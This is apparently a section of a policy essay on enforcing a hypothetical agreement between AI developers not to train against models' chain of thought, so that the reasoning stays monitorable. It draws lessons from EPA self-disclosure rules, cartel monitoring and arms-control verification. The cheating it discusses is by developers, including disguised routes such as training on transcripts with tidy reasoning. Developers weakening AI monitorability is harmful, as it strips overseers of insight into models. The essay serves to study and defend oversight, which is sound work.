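The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy keeps these elements separate. A company that finds its own violation of environmental law must disclose it in writing within 21 days and, in most cases, correct it within 60. Civil penalties generally have two parts, one based on the seriousness of the violation and one that recovers what the company gained from it. If the company meets all nine of the policy's conditions, the EPA waives the first part but may still collect the second.

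The other conditions prevent abuse of the offer. The company must disclose the violation before the EPA or another regulator would probably have found it, and gets no credit for violations found through legally required monitoring. It must also prevent a recurrence. A company cannot get leniency if the violation caused serious actual harm, or if the company committed the same or a closely related violation at the same facility in the past three years. If the company found the violation by chance rather than through systematic checks, the reduction is 75%.

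Alder and Birch's agreement would need similar limits, and they would be close together. Suppose Birch has cheated for a year and gained 2 points. If it keeps quiet, it faces a 64% chance of a three-year penalty that would take away about 4.4 points, an average loss of 2.8, so it will confess only if it would lose less than that by confessing. But the penalty for confessing must also be large enough that Birch cannot profit by cheating first and confessing later. A penalty of 2 points is too small, because it comes a year later and so is worth only 1.6 when Birch decides to cheat. Birch has to lose 2.5 points to cancel the gain, and another 0.2 because a developer that confesses also escapes the risk of a false alarm. The penalty for confessing must therefore be between about 2.7 and 2.8 points.

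The penalty for confessing therefore has to lie between about 2.7 and 2.8 points, a range too narrow to hit in practice. A better test would widen it. If the chance of detection were 88%, Birch would lose 3.9 points on average by staying silent, and the developers could set the penalty for confessing anywhere between 2.7 and 3.9. So leniency works best alongside strong monitoring and cannot do much to replace it.

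Accidental breaches need gentler treatment, since the developer gained little or nothing and the agreement depends on it to look for its own mistakes. The EPA promises not to ask routinely for companies' internal audit reports, so that companies can look for problems without inviting an investigation. That promise would be harder to copy for AI, because an auditor of Birch's training needs to read the same records that Birch would search for its own faults. The auditor could instead promise to treat a fault as disclosed if Birch has recorded it in its internal log with a date and a correction.

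Under the EPA's policy, the 21 days start when anyone who works for the company or acts on its behalf has good objective grounds to suspect a violation. If the same rule applied to an AI company, the 21 days would start when one engineer noticed that reward code could read the chain of thought, even if managers heard about it a month later. Accidents like those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported in 2026 could qualify for leniency under such a rule only if someone had recorded when staff first noticed them.

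The EPA's original 1995 policy allowed ten days for disclosure, a deadline the agency later adjusted. According to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*, 53 of the first 274 disclosures were late, about half of the late ones met every other condition, and most arrived between 10 and 20 days after discovery. The agency concluded that a 21-day limit would cover companies trying in good faith to comply. Parties to an AI agreement have no such record, but they could set a first deadline and commit to revising it after a fixed number of reports.

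### Choosing the penalty

In the calculations so far, Alder punishes Birch by dropping the practice too. The main advantage of this punishment is that Alder can impose it without anyone's permission. But it also makes Alder's own models harder to monitor, which weakens the threat.

The penalty works much less well as more developers join. Suppose five companies have promised to comply, an auditor tests each of them every year, and all five suspend the practice if any one fails. If each company's test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% a year. For a three-year suspension to deter breaches, the test would have to catch 96% of them, compared with 61% when only one company's training is in doubt. For a permanent suspension, it would have to catch 63%, compared with 35%. Green and Porter's firms have to accept collective punishment because a low price doesn't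 show which firm cheated, but developers don't have to if each has its own test result.

A payment from the accused to the others avoids the waste. With false alarms at 5% and a 64% chance of detection, Birch would have to pay about 4.2 points after a flag. That deters Birch about as well as a three-year suspension, under which Birch would lose 4.4 points and Alder a similar amount. When the alarm is false, Birch loses money unfairly, but Alder gains it. If the same rule applies to both developers, the unfair payments even out over time. Sugaya and Wolitzky make this distinction between transferring future benefits and destroying them.

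| Penalty | Who bears the cost | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals drop the practice too | Everyone, including those who complied | A rival willing to weaken its own monitoring |
| Payment to the other parties | The accused | A finding against one developer, and money that the others can reach |
| Withdrawal of the model or a delayed release | The accused and its customers | The accused developer's consent, or a court or government |
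| Publication of the finding | The accused | Customers, staff or regulators who care |
| Closer inspection for several years | The accused, and whoever pays the inspectors | Continued access |

Publication is quick and easy, but its deterrent effect is hard to predict. A business customer that chose Birch for its low price may not mind that Birch penalised its model's reasoning. Closer inspection is a weak deterrent by itself, but it makes a second breach riskier and does little harm to a wrongly accused developer. It would suit a first flag based on doubtful evidence. Payment or withdrawal would be reserved for a second flag or for a document that proves the breach.

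Payments and withdrawals both need Birch's cooperation when it has least reason to cooperate. To help with this, each developer could deposit the 4.2 points with a neutral holder when it signs, and the holder would release the money on the auditor's finding. The deposit is more than two years' benefit from the agreement, so a developer short of cash might refuse to join. Paying forfeited deposits to rivals would also give developers a reason to press for findings against one another. The holder could pay a third party instead, but then each false alarm would leave the developers worse off as a group, as a suspension does, though only the accused would bear the loss.

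## How cartels have dealt with cheating noticed late

The members of a cartel promise one another to keep prices high, and each can gain by secretly charging less. They have the same trouble enforcing their promises as the parties to an agreement not to train on the chain of thought, though their aims are entirely different. Cartel records show what firms did when evidence of cheating was late or doubtful.

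### Inferring a price cut from lost customers

Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treats detecting secret price cuts as the central problem of collusion. Once rivals know about a price cut, they match it, and it is no longer profitable. If they are slow to notice cuts, the cartel has to ask less of its members, for example by setting a price only slightly above the competitive one.

Rivals will soon find out about a secret discount that a seller offers to many small buyers. If each buyer has a 1% chance of revealing it to a rival, the chance that at least one does is 63% with 100 buyers and almost 100% with 1,000. Secret discounts therefore go to a few large buyers. Birch's penalties on its model's reasoning are similar to a private deal with one large buyer, because only a few engineers need to know about them.

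A price cut helps the seller only if it wins customers, so rivals that cannot see a discount can still notice the customers they lose. But some customers would have left anyway, so a firm has to judge whether it has lost more than chance would explain. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20. With fair dice, a result at least that bad happens about 8% of the time. The chance of losing at least 40 rounds out of 100 is 2%, and 400 losses in 1,000 rounds would be practically impossible.

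Stigler calculated how much business a cheater could take before its rivals became suspicious. In one example, there are ten sellers and 100 customers, and each customer has a 90% chance of staying with its usual supplier. A cheater can raise its sales by about 5.4% at the expense of each rival, or about 50% in total. If the nine rivals pool their records, this total gain falls to about 29%. Pooling is less reliable if the cheater is one of the firms contributing records.

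Stigler considered his own evidence, which included advertising rates and steel prices, fairly favourable to the theory but not strong support for it. The theory is also discouraging for AI developers, because it implies that collusion works poorly when important buyers keep changing and is harder when the best common policy is unclear. Stigler gave the direction of research as one example of an unclear policy.

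### Price wars on the railways

From 1880 to 1886, the railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast ran a legal cartel called the Joint Executive Committee. Their consultant, Albert Fink, announced the official rate and had people count the railcars leaving Chicago, so the members knew how much grain each railway carried, but not what it actually charged.

In *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983), Porter used 328 weeks of data to test whether the cartel's price wars fitted the trigger-price model he had developed with Green. He had to separate changes in the railways' behaviour from changes in demand. Winter ice on the Great Lakes helped, because it closed a cheaper water route and shifted grain to the railways. A model that switched between two pricing patterns fitted the data clearly better than a model with only one.

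In a lecture on this work, Ellison (2022) put the average rate at about 28 cents per hundred pounds when the railways cooperated and 16 cents during price wars. At the start of the first price war, the rate dropped from 35 cents to 16 in a week, much too suddenly for a change in costs to explain it.

Price wars could have causes other than suspected cheating, so Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, looked for what set them off. His estimates imply that a week of cooperation was followed by another about 97% of the time, and a week of price war by another about 93% of the time. Price wars therefore came in long runs, as the trigger model predicts. They were somewhat more likely to begin after one railway carried an unusually large share of the grain, or after total traffic was unexpectedly high.

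However, these effects were only marginally significant and too weak to deter cheating. By Ellison's account, a railway that cheated could gain about 10% in market share while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points. He also found some signs of secret price cuts. With only 8 to 11 price wars to study, it is hard to tell whether Fink was too reluctant to punish or relied on a better signal that does not appear in the data.

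Other studies have proposed different causes. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) found that the cartel's unstable periods were set off by unexpected changes in New York grain prices, not by unusual market shares. This is consistent with a trigger model in which honest firms punish one another after bad luck. *The JEC Revisited* suggests that the railways' heavy debts made them less likely to keep to an agreement. A cartel of express carriers, whose members were all creditors, had no breakdowns in the same period.

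It is even uncertain when the railways were cooperating. In the data that Mariuzzo and Walsh compiled, they cooperated in 62% of weeks according to contemporary reports, 75% according to Porter's estimate, and 77% judging by rates published in an 1893 report. The cartel was legal, had only a few members and counted their traffic directly, whereas Alder and Birch would have much less information.

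### Accusations at the Sugar Institute

In December 1927, fourteen firms with nearly all US cane sugar refining capacity formed the Sugar Institute. According to Genesove and Mullin's *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, the institute enforced rules of trade that made secret price cuts easier to detect, but never fixed prices, production quotas or market shares. Refiners had to announce their prices openly and offer every customer the same terms. They also had to report every sale of damaged sugar, because a refiner could otherwise give a favoured customer a discount by calling good sugar damaged.

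Louis Placé, the vice president of one refinery, wrote more than 500 pages of candid notes on the Institute's meetings between January 1929 and mid-1930. The notes show that a refiner that suspected a rival of cheating was expected to make its case before retaliating. In March 1929, one refiner, American, accused another, Federal, of giving a hidden discount by loading barges without charge. The two firms argued over whether the phrase "free on board" included loading, so Federal may have broken the rule or just read it differently.

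In another case, an investigator produced an invoice that seemed to prove the refiner Godchaux had sold sugar to a forbidden broker. Placé examined it and concluded that it was only part of Godchaux's bookkeeping. The Institute told its members about the error, although Placé still believed the broker would eventually sell the sugar.

The refiners did cheat. One gave a Detroit chain store a secret discount, and another knowingly sold to a dummy company acting for the forbidden broker. When a single incident was discovered, the refiner usually confessed, offered a justification or blamed its broker, and then stopped. If a violation was open or persistent, rivals normally only matched it, answering a cut in freight charges with an equal cut. Refiners threatened a general return to competition only in the South, where violations were widespread.

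The refiners tolerated some cheating to avoid punishing honest firms, unlike firms in the trigger-price model, which punish one another even after false alarms so that nobody will cheat. The refiners' margin still rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds when the Institute began, and more than doubled as a share of the price.

The refiners lost little by retaliating mildly because they met every week and could stop a violation soon after discovering it. Birch's penalties could affect a whole generation of models before Alder learned of them, so Alder would lose more by forgiving a first breach. But the hearings would still be useful to developers, since a low monitorability score can have several explanations.

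The Institute's rules also inconvenienced some large buyers in Buffalo, who asked for delivery by barge and were willing to pay the higher rail rate. The Institute refused because barge deliveries made it easier to hide discounts. Alder and Birch might similarly forbid every grader from seeing the chain of thought, including graders that would do no harm, because an auditor could check a complete ban more easily than a partial one.

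Refiners kept finding ways around the rules. The Institute first banned them from storing sugar in customers' warehouses. When some switched to warehouses connected to brokers, it banned that too. A rule against penalising the chain of thought would probably need similar amendments, for example to cover training on transcripts chosen for their short, tidy reasoning.

### Reporting sales and paying for the excess

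Several later cartels gave each member a sales quota and relied on members to report their own sales. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how these schemes worked. The table includes a 1926 agreement that used similar methods.

| Cartel | How members reported | What happened when a member exceeded its quota |
|---|---|---|
| Lysine, early 1990s to 1995 | Sales figures to one producer, which compiled monthly scorecards for quarterly meetings | It had to buy from members below their quotas |
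| Citric acid, 1991 to 1995 | Monthly sales to one producer, with checks by Swiss auditors | It had to buy from members below their quotas the following year |
| Vitamins | Quarterly meetings to compare market shares with quotas | Members adjusted their sales and made compensating payments |
| International Steel Agreement, 1926 | Monthly production by country | A fine of $4 for each excess ton |

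The payments let a cartel correct an imbalance without a price war, but they also gave members a reason to underreport their sales. In the lysine cartel, which sold an additive for animal feed, Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the auditors. Another member, Cheil, said it had given its partners misleading figures. Harrington and Skrzypacz still consider the agreement largely successful, and their model explains why firms might mostly report the truth.

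Suppose five firms agree that each will pay $100 for every ton it reports selling, split equally among the other four. A firm that takes a one-ton sale from a rival pays $100 and loses the $25 it would have received if the rival had made the sale. The scheme therefore works like a $125 tax on each ton taken from a rival, which makes undercutting less attractive.

A firm could avoid the payment by hiding the sale. To prevent this, the firms in the model make the cartel more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low. A firm that hides 1,000 tons saves $100,000. If the cartel's survival is worth $20 million to each firm, raising the chance of collapse by half a percentage point costs the firm an expected $100,000, so a false report that raises it by at least that much gains the firm nothing. Exaggerating sales is also risky, because collapse is more likely when the reported total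 is more than the market could buy.

Honest firms will sometimes report low sales because demand was low, so the cartel can collapse even if nobody cheats. The scheme works only if demand is fairly steady. In a simple version with five firms and demand equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, the highest possible demand must be less than about 1.7 times the lowest. The scheme can also work if firms report only every few periods. Harrington and Skrzypacz calculate that very patient firms can then tolerate somewhat more variable demand, partly because the cartel can collapse only after a report.

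They found little evidence that real cartels discussed what would make them collapse, and they assume that members understood the threat without spelling it out. They also assume in their model that price changes affect which firm makes a sale but not the total amount sold. They think this is plausible for lysine and citric acid because both are a tiny part of buyers' costs.

Truthful reporting in this model depends on a total that a false report would change. Alder and Birch's promise has no such total, so if Birch falsely reported that it had applied no penalties, no total would change. Reports on computing power would be easier to check, because an auditor could compare them with the number of chips a company owns. Compensation would also be harder to calculate than for a cartel, because cartel quotas are measured in tons and nobody has a comparable unit for the harm that a penalty does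 to a model's monitorability.

### How long cartels last

Cartels have lasted about five years on average across a range of studies. Many break down within a year, while others last five to ten years and a few last decades. Cheating and poor monitoring end some of them, but more often the main difficulty is that new competitors enter the market or members fail to adjust their agreement when conditions change. Successful cartels invest in monitoring rather than relying only on punishment after the fact.

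Levenstein's *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion* used documents from the bromine cartel of 1885 to 1914 to test the theory of repeated games. She found that several factors in the theory mattered to the cartel's success, including the discount rate, the information available to firms and what they expected of one another.

An average life of five years corresponds to a constant 20% chance of breakdown each year. If Alder and Birch expected the same risk, the longest tolerable lag would again be 3.1 years for a perfectly patient Birch and 2.1 years for one with a discount factor of 0.9. But a constant risk describes cartels only roughly, because they tend to fail either early or late.

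These averages come only from cartels that were discovered. Stigler pointed out that the literature overrepresents conspiracies that collapsed because of price-cutting, since those that avoided it are less likely to come to light. Cheating that nobody noticed is also missing from the record. Much of the evidence about the lysine producers' false reports comes from the European Commission's case against them, and a cheater that escaped both its rivals and the authorities would have left little evidence. The record therefore cannot show how much secret cheating a cartel can survive.

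### Weekly sales and yearly models

Cartels usually get new evidence much more often than AI developers would. If cheating shifts some measure by half a standard deviation, the parties need about 25 independent observations to catch 80% of breaches with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A railway with weekly figures would have them in six months, while a developer whose rival releases three models a year would wait more than eight years.

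The number of models needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. If Birch's penalties lowered its monitorability score by two standard deviations, as in the earlier example, two models would be enough. But models from one developer may share data and methods, so three of them can provide less evidence than three independent observations.

A secret price cut is also only worth making if it wins customers, and rivals can look for that shift. Birch's penalties could pay for themselves by lowering its costs, even if Birch kept its prices the same and won no customers from Alder. Market data would then contain no sign of the breach.

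Developers have one advantage over most modern cartels, which have to hide from the authorities. If their agreement is legal, Alder and Birch could sign a public contract, keep complete records and hire an auditor openly.

### What competition law allows

Harrington and Skrzypacz advise competition authorities to look for rivals that exchange sales reports, compensate one another and have periodic price wars. An agreement between AI developers could similarly include shared test results, payments from an accused developer to its rivals, and suspensions after a failed test. Its purpose would differ, but it could still raise prices because a model that reasons at length costs more to run.

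In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, but not every exchange of information between rivals. In 1921, the Supreme Court ruled against hardwood producers that had shared detailed reports on their sales and prices, but in 1925 it allowed flooring manufacturers to share average costs and figures on past sales. European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts some that bring improvements and give consumers a fair share of the benefit.

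Asking officials to review an agreement in advance does not guarantee legal protection. The Department of Justice reviewed the Sugar Institute's original code but later prosecuted its members. In 1936 the Supreme Court outlawed most of the Institute's practices. A law requiring developers to leave the chain of thought alone during training would be safer for them than a private agreement, because they would be obeying the same rule instead of agreeing on one among themselves.

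Without such a law, Alder and Birch could reduce the risk by exchanging as little as possible. The neutral auditor that protects their trade secrets could also protect any sales figures it needed to calculate a penalty, and the penalty could be paid to a third party instead of a rival. A joint decision to delay Birch's next model would be harder to defend, because it would directly restrict what customers could buy.

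Meetings about an alleged breach carry their own legal risk, because the discussion can easily turn to costs and future products. The Sugar Institute's lawyer would not let its members negotiate over production limits. Lawyers for AI developers would probably want to restrict talk of prices and release dates in the same way, even if release dates affected how soon a breach could be discovered.

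## How arms-control treaties have dealt with violations noticed late

States that limit their weapons by treaty, like parties to an agreement on AI training, worry that another party may cheat for years before anyone can prove it. In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published "After Detection—What?" in Foreign Affairs. Iklé argued that a state thinking of breaking a treaty also considers how the other parties would respond if they discovered the violation. Even near-certain detection will not deter a state that expects to discourage, evade or absorb their response.

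Iklé sorted the possible consequences of a violation in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the think tank RAND. World opinion may turn against the violator, and the injured country may respond politically. It may also take military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or measures that go further. Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that Iklé thought restoring the old situation was a weak threat, because a violator would end up no worse off than before the treaty if caught and better off if not. Going further deters better, but it requires a "double sacrifice" from the injured country, which must spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

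In those terms, Alder's threat to drop the practice is restorative. It can deter Birch only because Birch values the agreement, which gives it 3 points a year instead of 1. If Birch saw the agreement only as cover for cheating, and compliance was worth only 1, it would lose nothing when the agreement ended, and no lag would be tolerable. A harsher response that left Birch with −1 a year would raise the tolerable lag from 3.1 years to 4.9 at a discount factor of 0.8, but it would also hurt Alder. Iklé doubted that injured countries would keep up such pressure, because they usually have other long-term policies that they don't want to jeopardise.

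According to Roberts, the tools for responding to violations had improved by 2001. The United States had joined more than 30 arms-control measures, many with their own bodies for handling complaints. But treaties with many members created a new difficulty, because a violation may threaten only some of them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. An agreement among several AI developers could have the same weakness if Birch's cheaper model took customers only from Alder.

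### How soon is soon enough

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. It bases its deadline for noticing a diversion on the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA assumes that the state already has the facilities, has tested the process and has built the rest of the device. The estimates exclude the time needed for transport and final assembly.

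An earlier version of the rule, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, was that detection time "should correspond approximately to estimated conversion times". The last column below gives the IAEA's traditional goals, which it could relax for states where it had found no sign of undeclared material.

| Material | Conversion time | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|
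| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides, other compounds or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals concern a "significant quantity", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, from which a state might be able to make a bomb. For metal, the one-month goal is at least three times the conversion time, so a state could finish the bomb parts before the agency was due to detect the diversion. Even where the goal equals the conversion time, detection on the last permitted day leaves no time to act. Gan's response window avoids this by subtracting the time a response takes.

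Birch's model reaches the public six months after Birch adds its penalties. If Alder needs four months to train a model in response, the same subtraction shows that it must learn of the breach within two months to be ready by Birch's launch. A system card published at launch comes four months too late. It would also be useful to copy the IAEA, which sets shorter deadlines for material closer to a weapon. Auditors could check small experiments for penalties once a year, but they would need to check the last stage of training before a launch within days or weeks.

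### Choosing when to look

An inspector who can make only a few visits a year has to decide when to make them, knowing that a violator is also deciding when to start. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) analyses this contest as a game. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) sets out a version in which a thorough inspection at the end of each year is certain to find any violation. During the year, the inspector makes lighter, interim inspections, which may miss a violation already under way. The facility's operator sees each inspection and can wait until it is over before starting to cheat.

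Take a single interim inspection at time τ in a year of length T, and let x be the chance that it misses a violation. An operator that starts on the first day gets caught at τ with probability 1 − x and otherwise at the end of the year, so its violation lasts on average

(1 − x)τ + xT

An operator that waits until just after the inspection can cheat for the rest of the year, T − τ. If the inspector comes late, starting at once pays better, and if the inspector comes early, waiting does. The inspector does best to make the two equal, which gives

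τ = T(1 − x) / (2 − x)

A perfect inspection should therefore come at six months, and the violation then lasts six months whichever way the operator plays. An inspection that misses half of all violations should come after four months, and the violation lasts eight. With k interim inspections the average time to detection is

T / (1 + k(1 − x))

| Interim inspections a year | Months to detection if they never miss | If they miss 50% | If they miss 70% |
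|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

The inspector loses nothing by publishing this schedule in advance, because surprise doesn't help against an operator that can wait for the inspector to leave. Surprise does help when the operator cannot tell whether an inspection has taken place. With one perfect inspection at a random, hidden time, the average falls from 6 months to T/e, or 4.4 months. The inspection should then have a 29% chance of taking place by the end of month three and a 69% chance by the end of month six, and it should always take place before the last third of the year. An auditor could get this advantage over Birch if Birch's training logs went automatically to a store that the auditor could read without Birch knowing when.

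If there are no false alarms, the operator complies when the penalty for being caught exceeds its monthly gain multiplied by the average number of months to detection. Birch gains 2 points a year, so with one perfect interim inspection and no discounting, a penalty of just over 1 point would be enough.

False alarms can prevent inspections from deterring violations. In a numerical example from Avenhaus and Krieger, each inspection has a 20% chance of catching a violation and a 5% chance of leading to a false accusation against an honest operator, and a false accusation does the operator half as much harm as a true one. The operator prefers to cheat no matter how many inspections there are, because each extra inspection also increases the harm it can expect from false accusations if it complies. Without false alarms, 23 inspections would have made it comply.

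Hiding the inspections also means the inspector must switch from a fixed schedule to a random one. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, takes this as a warning that a small change in what each side knows can completely change the solution to such a problem.

The assumption that fits AI developers least well is that a perfect inspection takes place at the end of the year. If Birch is only audited every six months, and each audit has a 30% chance of finding the penalties, a breach that starts just after an audit lasts 20 months on average. With a perfect year-end inspection and one interim check that also has a 30% chance of finding them, it would last 9.2 months.

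### Three violations

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When the convention came into force in March 1975, the Soviet Union was already expanding its biological weapons programme, much of it inside an organisation that was presented as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise.

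In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States publicly questioned Soviet compliance in March 1980, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The United States also accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. According to Roberts, the failure of the yellow rain case led many friendly governments to conclude that they could not trust American evidence.

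There was no further progress until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the secret institutes, defected to Britain. The British and American governments protested privately to Mikhail Gorbachev in the spring of 1990. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme existed in 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force. Russia agreed to exchange visits with the two countries, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s before British and American visitors had seen Russia's military laboratories.

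The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, so that they could not easily guide a nationwide missile defence. Around 1980 the Soviet Union began building one, the Krasnoyarsk radar, in central Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. American satellites spotted it in mid-1983, and in January 1984 President Ronald Reagan reported to Congress that it was almost certainly a violation.

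The Soviet government maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. In August 1988 the United States declared that it would not conclude any new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. The Soviet Union agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar, which never went into operation, and admitted a month later that it had broken the treaty.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American officials say Russia began flight-testing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, in about 2008. They say Russia disguised the programme by firing the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for some other types of missile, and over short distances from a mobile one.

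The United States began to suspect around 2011 that Russia was violating the INF Treaty, raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014. On 4 December 2018 it gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. In January 2019 Russia displayed a missile container and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's limit. The United States dismissed the display because nobody can measure a missile's range from its container. When the deadline passed, the United States suspended its obligations and gave the required six months' notice, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile, the kind of response Iklé meant by a restorative measure.

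The table counts years from the start of each breach. For the radar and the missile, the starting dates are approximate.

| Breach | Years to suspicion | Years to public accusation | Years to serious pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons, from March 1975 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, from about 1980 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 9M729 missile, from about 2008 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

In each case the injured side took longer to get from suspicion to serious pressure (11, 5 and 7 years) than it had taken to become suspicious. Instant detection would have saved three or four years at most. This strongly supports Iklé, though three famous disputes are a small sample that excludes violations settled quietly or never found.

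With Alder and Birch's payoffs and a yearly discount factor of 0.8, a response ten years away has a weight of 0.11, well below the 0.5 needed for deterrence. A government that plans over decades might have a factor of 0.95, which gives weights of 0.60 after ten years and 0.46 after fifteen. So even a very patient state would have had little to fear from the response to the germ weapons.

The radar case ended best for the injured side, even though pressure took eight years to build. The Soviet Union needed most of that time to construct the radar, satellites could watch the construction, and the United States could withhold something Soviet leaders wanted. Russia, by contrast, had already deployed its missile when it received the 60-day deadline. The INF Treaty had originally given both sides up to three years to destroy their missiles, so 60 days was probably too short for a verified return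 to compliance. The deadline worked more as an ultimatum than as a grace period that might rescue an agreement.

### Inspections that reveal too much

The INF Treaty had some of the most intrusive inspections of the Cold War, but under its terms they ended in 2001, several years before Russia tested the 9M729 missile. Most arms-control proposals never got as far as inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the other things inspectors see while checking compliance.

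In one model of arms control, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. The monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, which sets a minimum level of access. It must also reveal little enough that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned by attacking or building up its own forces, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, the two states cannot make a deal, although both would be better off with one.

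If inspectors learned only whether the other side was complying, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, even when a cheater could arm quickly and its rival could respond only slowly. A state that learns of cheating at once is no worse off than it would have been without an agreement, and until then it has saved the cost of arming. This implies that a slow response makes an AI agreement unworkable only if detection is also slow or inspections reveal too much.

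Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies and newspapers could count them. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, because civilian factories and conscripts could quickly be put to military use, and only inspectors could have told civilian from military use. Britain resisted inspections, partly because it feared they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

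The most troubling example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this because he feared for his life and his regime. The disputed sites included his palaces and the office that ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

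An online essay on AI verification is titled *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession*. Iraq shows how much that claim depends on verification bringing no significant risks. If Birch refused to let an auditor read its scoring code, Alder could not tell whether Birch was hiding a penalty or protecting years of research.

Other scholars put more weight on politics. Earlier work blamed domestic opposition for the failure of many negotiations. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are hard to satisfy precisely because adequate inspections would reveal so much. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must want a deal before its enforcement matters. These explanations are compatible, but AI developers have no such deal yet, so mutual willingness may be the more pressing issue for them.

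Negotiators have sometimes made inspections acceptable by limiting what inspectors learn. In the first round of INF talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. In the second round it proposed to monitor a single Soviet factory with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the gate was banned, without revealing the details of permitted missiles. Both sides knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but the risk was small enough to accept.

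Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, extend the same idea with an imaging system meant to confirm that an object is a real warhead without disclosing its secret shape. The system uses a zero-knowledge protocol, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it. In their demonstration, it accepted a true match and rejected a false one. An auditor might use a similar method to show that Birch's scoring code never reads the chain of thought, while keeping the code private.

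The essay on refusal suggests zero-knowledge proofs for small volumes of confidential data, and scoring code is small. Proving that this was the code that ran would be harder, because it involves the records of an entire training run.

### A line of code instead of a radar

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI but calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear treaties rest on both sides accepting that they are equally vulnerable. An AI race may offer no such basis for restraint, because the winner might gain a lasting monopoly. The treaties are therefore a better guide to how detection works than to whether rivals will hold back.

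Like the Krasnoyarsk radar, a forbidden architecture is hard to keep secret. Birch's penalties are more like the Soviet germ-weapons programme, because they are a small addition to otherwise legitimate work and look much like it from outside. The outbreak at Sverdlovsk raised suspicions about the Soviet programme, but a defector gave the first convincing account from inside only after the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for more than 14 years.

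An engineer can leave Birch far more easily than Pasechnik could leave the Soviet Union, and many AI researchers move between rival companies, which is a reason to expect breaches to be detected sooner. But Britain had an intelligence service that could question Pasechnik in secret, check his story and protect him. Alder could do little of that without legal trouble over trade secrets.

Alder also has no equivalent of a satellite. The most similar thing it can do is test Birch's released model, which is more like observing a missile test than observing a factory. Even missile tests misled observers for a time, because Russia had split the evidence between two activities that each looked permitted. If the agreement exempted experiments, Birch could do much the same by penalising a small research model's reasoning and then training its main model on the transcripts.

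Some of the dangers Coe and Vaynman describe are milder between companies, since inspecting Birch would not expose it to military attack or overthrow, as inspecting a state can. But inspectors looking for a breach at Birch could still see its secrets, much as inspectors investigating the office that had concealed Saddam's weapons programmes could also learn about his bodyguards, who worked for it. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that would report only whether a state had complied, but warn that this works only if both sides believe the third party is impartial and secure against spies. The United States reportedly used United Nations inspections in Iraq for its own intelligence. Birch would have a similar worry about an auditor whose staff might later work for Alder.
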